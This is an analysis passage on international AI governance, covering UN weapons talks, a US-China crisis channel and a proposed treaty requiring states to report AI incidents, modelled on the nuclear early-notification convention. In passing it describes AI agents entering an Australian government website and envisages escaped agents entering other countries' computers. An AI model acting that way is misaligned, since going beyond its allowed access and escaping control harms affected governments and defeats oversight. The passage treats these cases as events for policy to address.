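The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. Its members decide by consensus, so one government can block an agreement that all the others want. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed opening negotiations on a set of rules. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, activists accused Russia and the United States, among others, of preventing stronger language. "Technology is moving faster than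 diplomacy," said Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer. Max Tegmark, an AI researcher who campaigns for limits on the technology, complained that states were in their 14th year of just talking.

In New York, Russia sponsored a text that affirmed the UN's role in AI but left out military uses. In Geneva, where military uses were the only subject, campaigners named Russia as the main obstacle. A government can sincerely support UN leadership when it produces general advice and still resist it when the result might bind its own army.

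The consensus rule explains only part of the delay. If the Geneva talks moved to the General Assembly, a majority could adopt a text within a few months, but the states that make the weapons could refuse to join. Negotiators of a treaty on frontier AI would face the same choice. The United States and China could veto any text that required consensus, and a text adopted by majority vote would not bind either of them.

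### Two governments or everyone

There is a strong case for starting with the United States and China. Most of the leading frontier developers work there, and the two governments went from agreeing to talk to announcing a channel in just over four months. Other countries would also benefit if the channel prevented a war caused by one side mistaking an AI accident for an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, without first settling their wider rivalry.

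A channel helps only if officials use it. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking". Regular calls about minor incidents would let officials learn each other's names and terms, and find out whether anyone answers while little is at stake. A line that both sides reserve for disasters might fail the first time someone tries it.

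The summer's incidents also show that a US-China channel can leave out other affected countries. OpenAI's agents entered an Australian government website, and the channel would have given the United States no reason to tell Australia. It also would not cover an agent from a French or British laboratory. Other governments have no vote on what counts as an incident, and if their hospitals or banks are attacked, they may never learn what the United States and China told each other about it.

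The two leaders may also agree to do very little. If Trump was right that China also wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", the two largest AI powers could keep each other informed and still let their companies take risks that fall on everyone else. Developing countries have good reason to object to that, but the General Assembly, their preferred forum, has not solved the problem either. The 79 votes for Russia's draft did not oblige anyone to warn them.

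The treaty on reporting nuclear accidents is one model for combining the two approaches. In April 1986, monitors in Sweden detected radiation from Chernobyl before the Soviet government announced the accident. Five months later, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident through the IAEA, and it entered into force a month after that. A state that has an accident must notify every country that may be physically affected, either directly or through the agency. Governments were able to act quickly because the duty was narrow and they had just seen how dangerous it could be for a state to stay silent about an accident.

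A similar agreement on AI could require a state to warn any country whose computers an escaped agent had entered. Governments could define that event more easily than a dangerous capability, and would not need to inspect laboratories or agree on how to regulate companies. They would have to pass laws requiring developers to report such events to them within a day or two. The United States would probably object to putting the UN in charge, but states could warn one another directly, as the nuclear convention allows.
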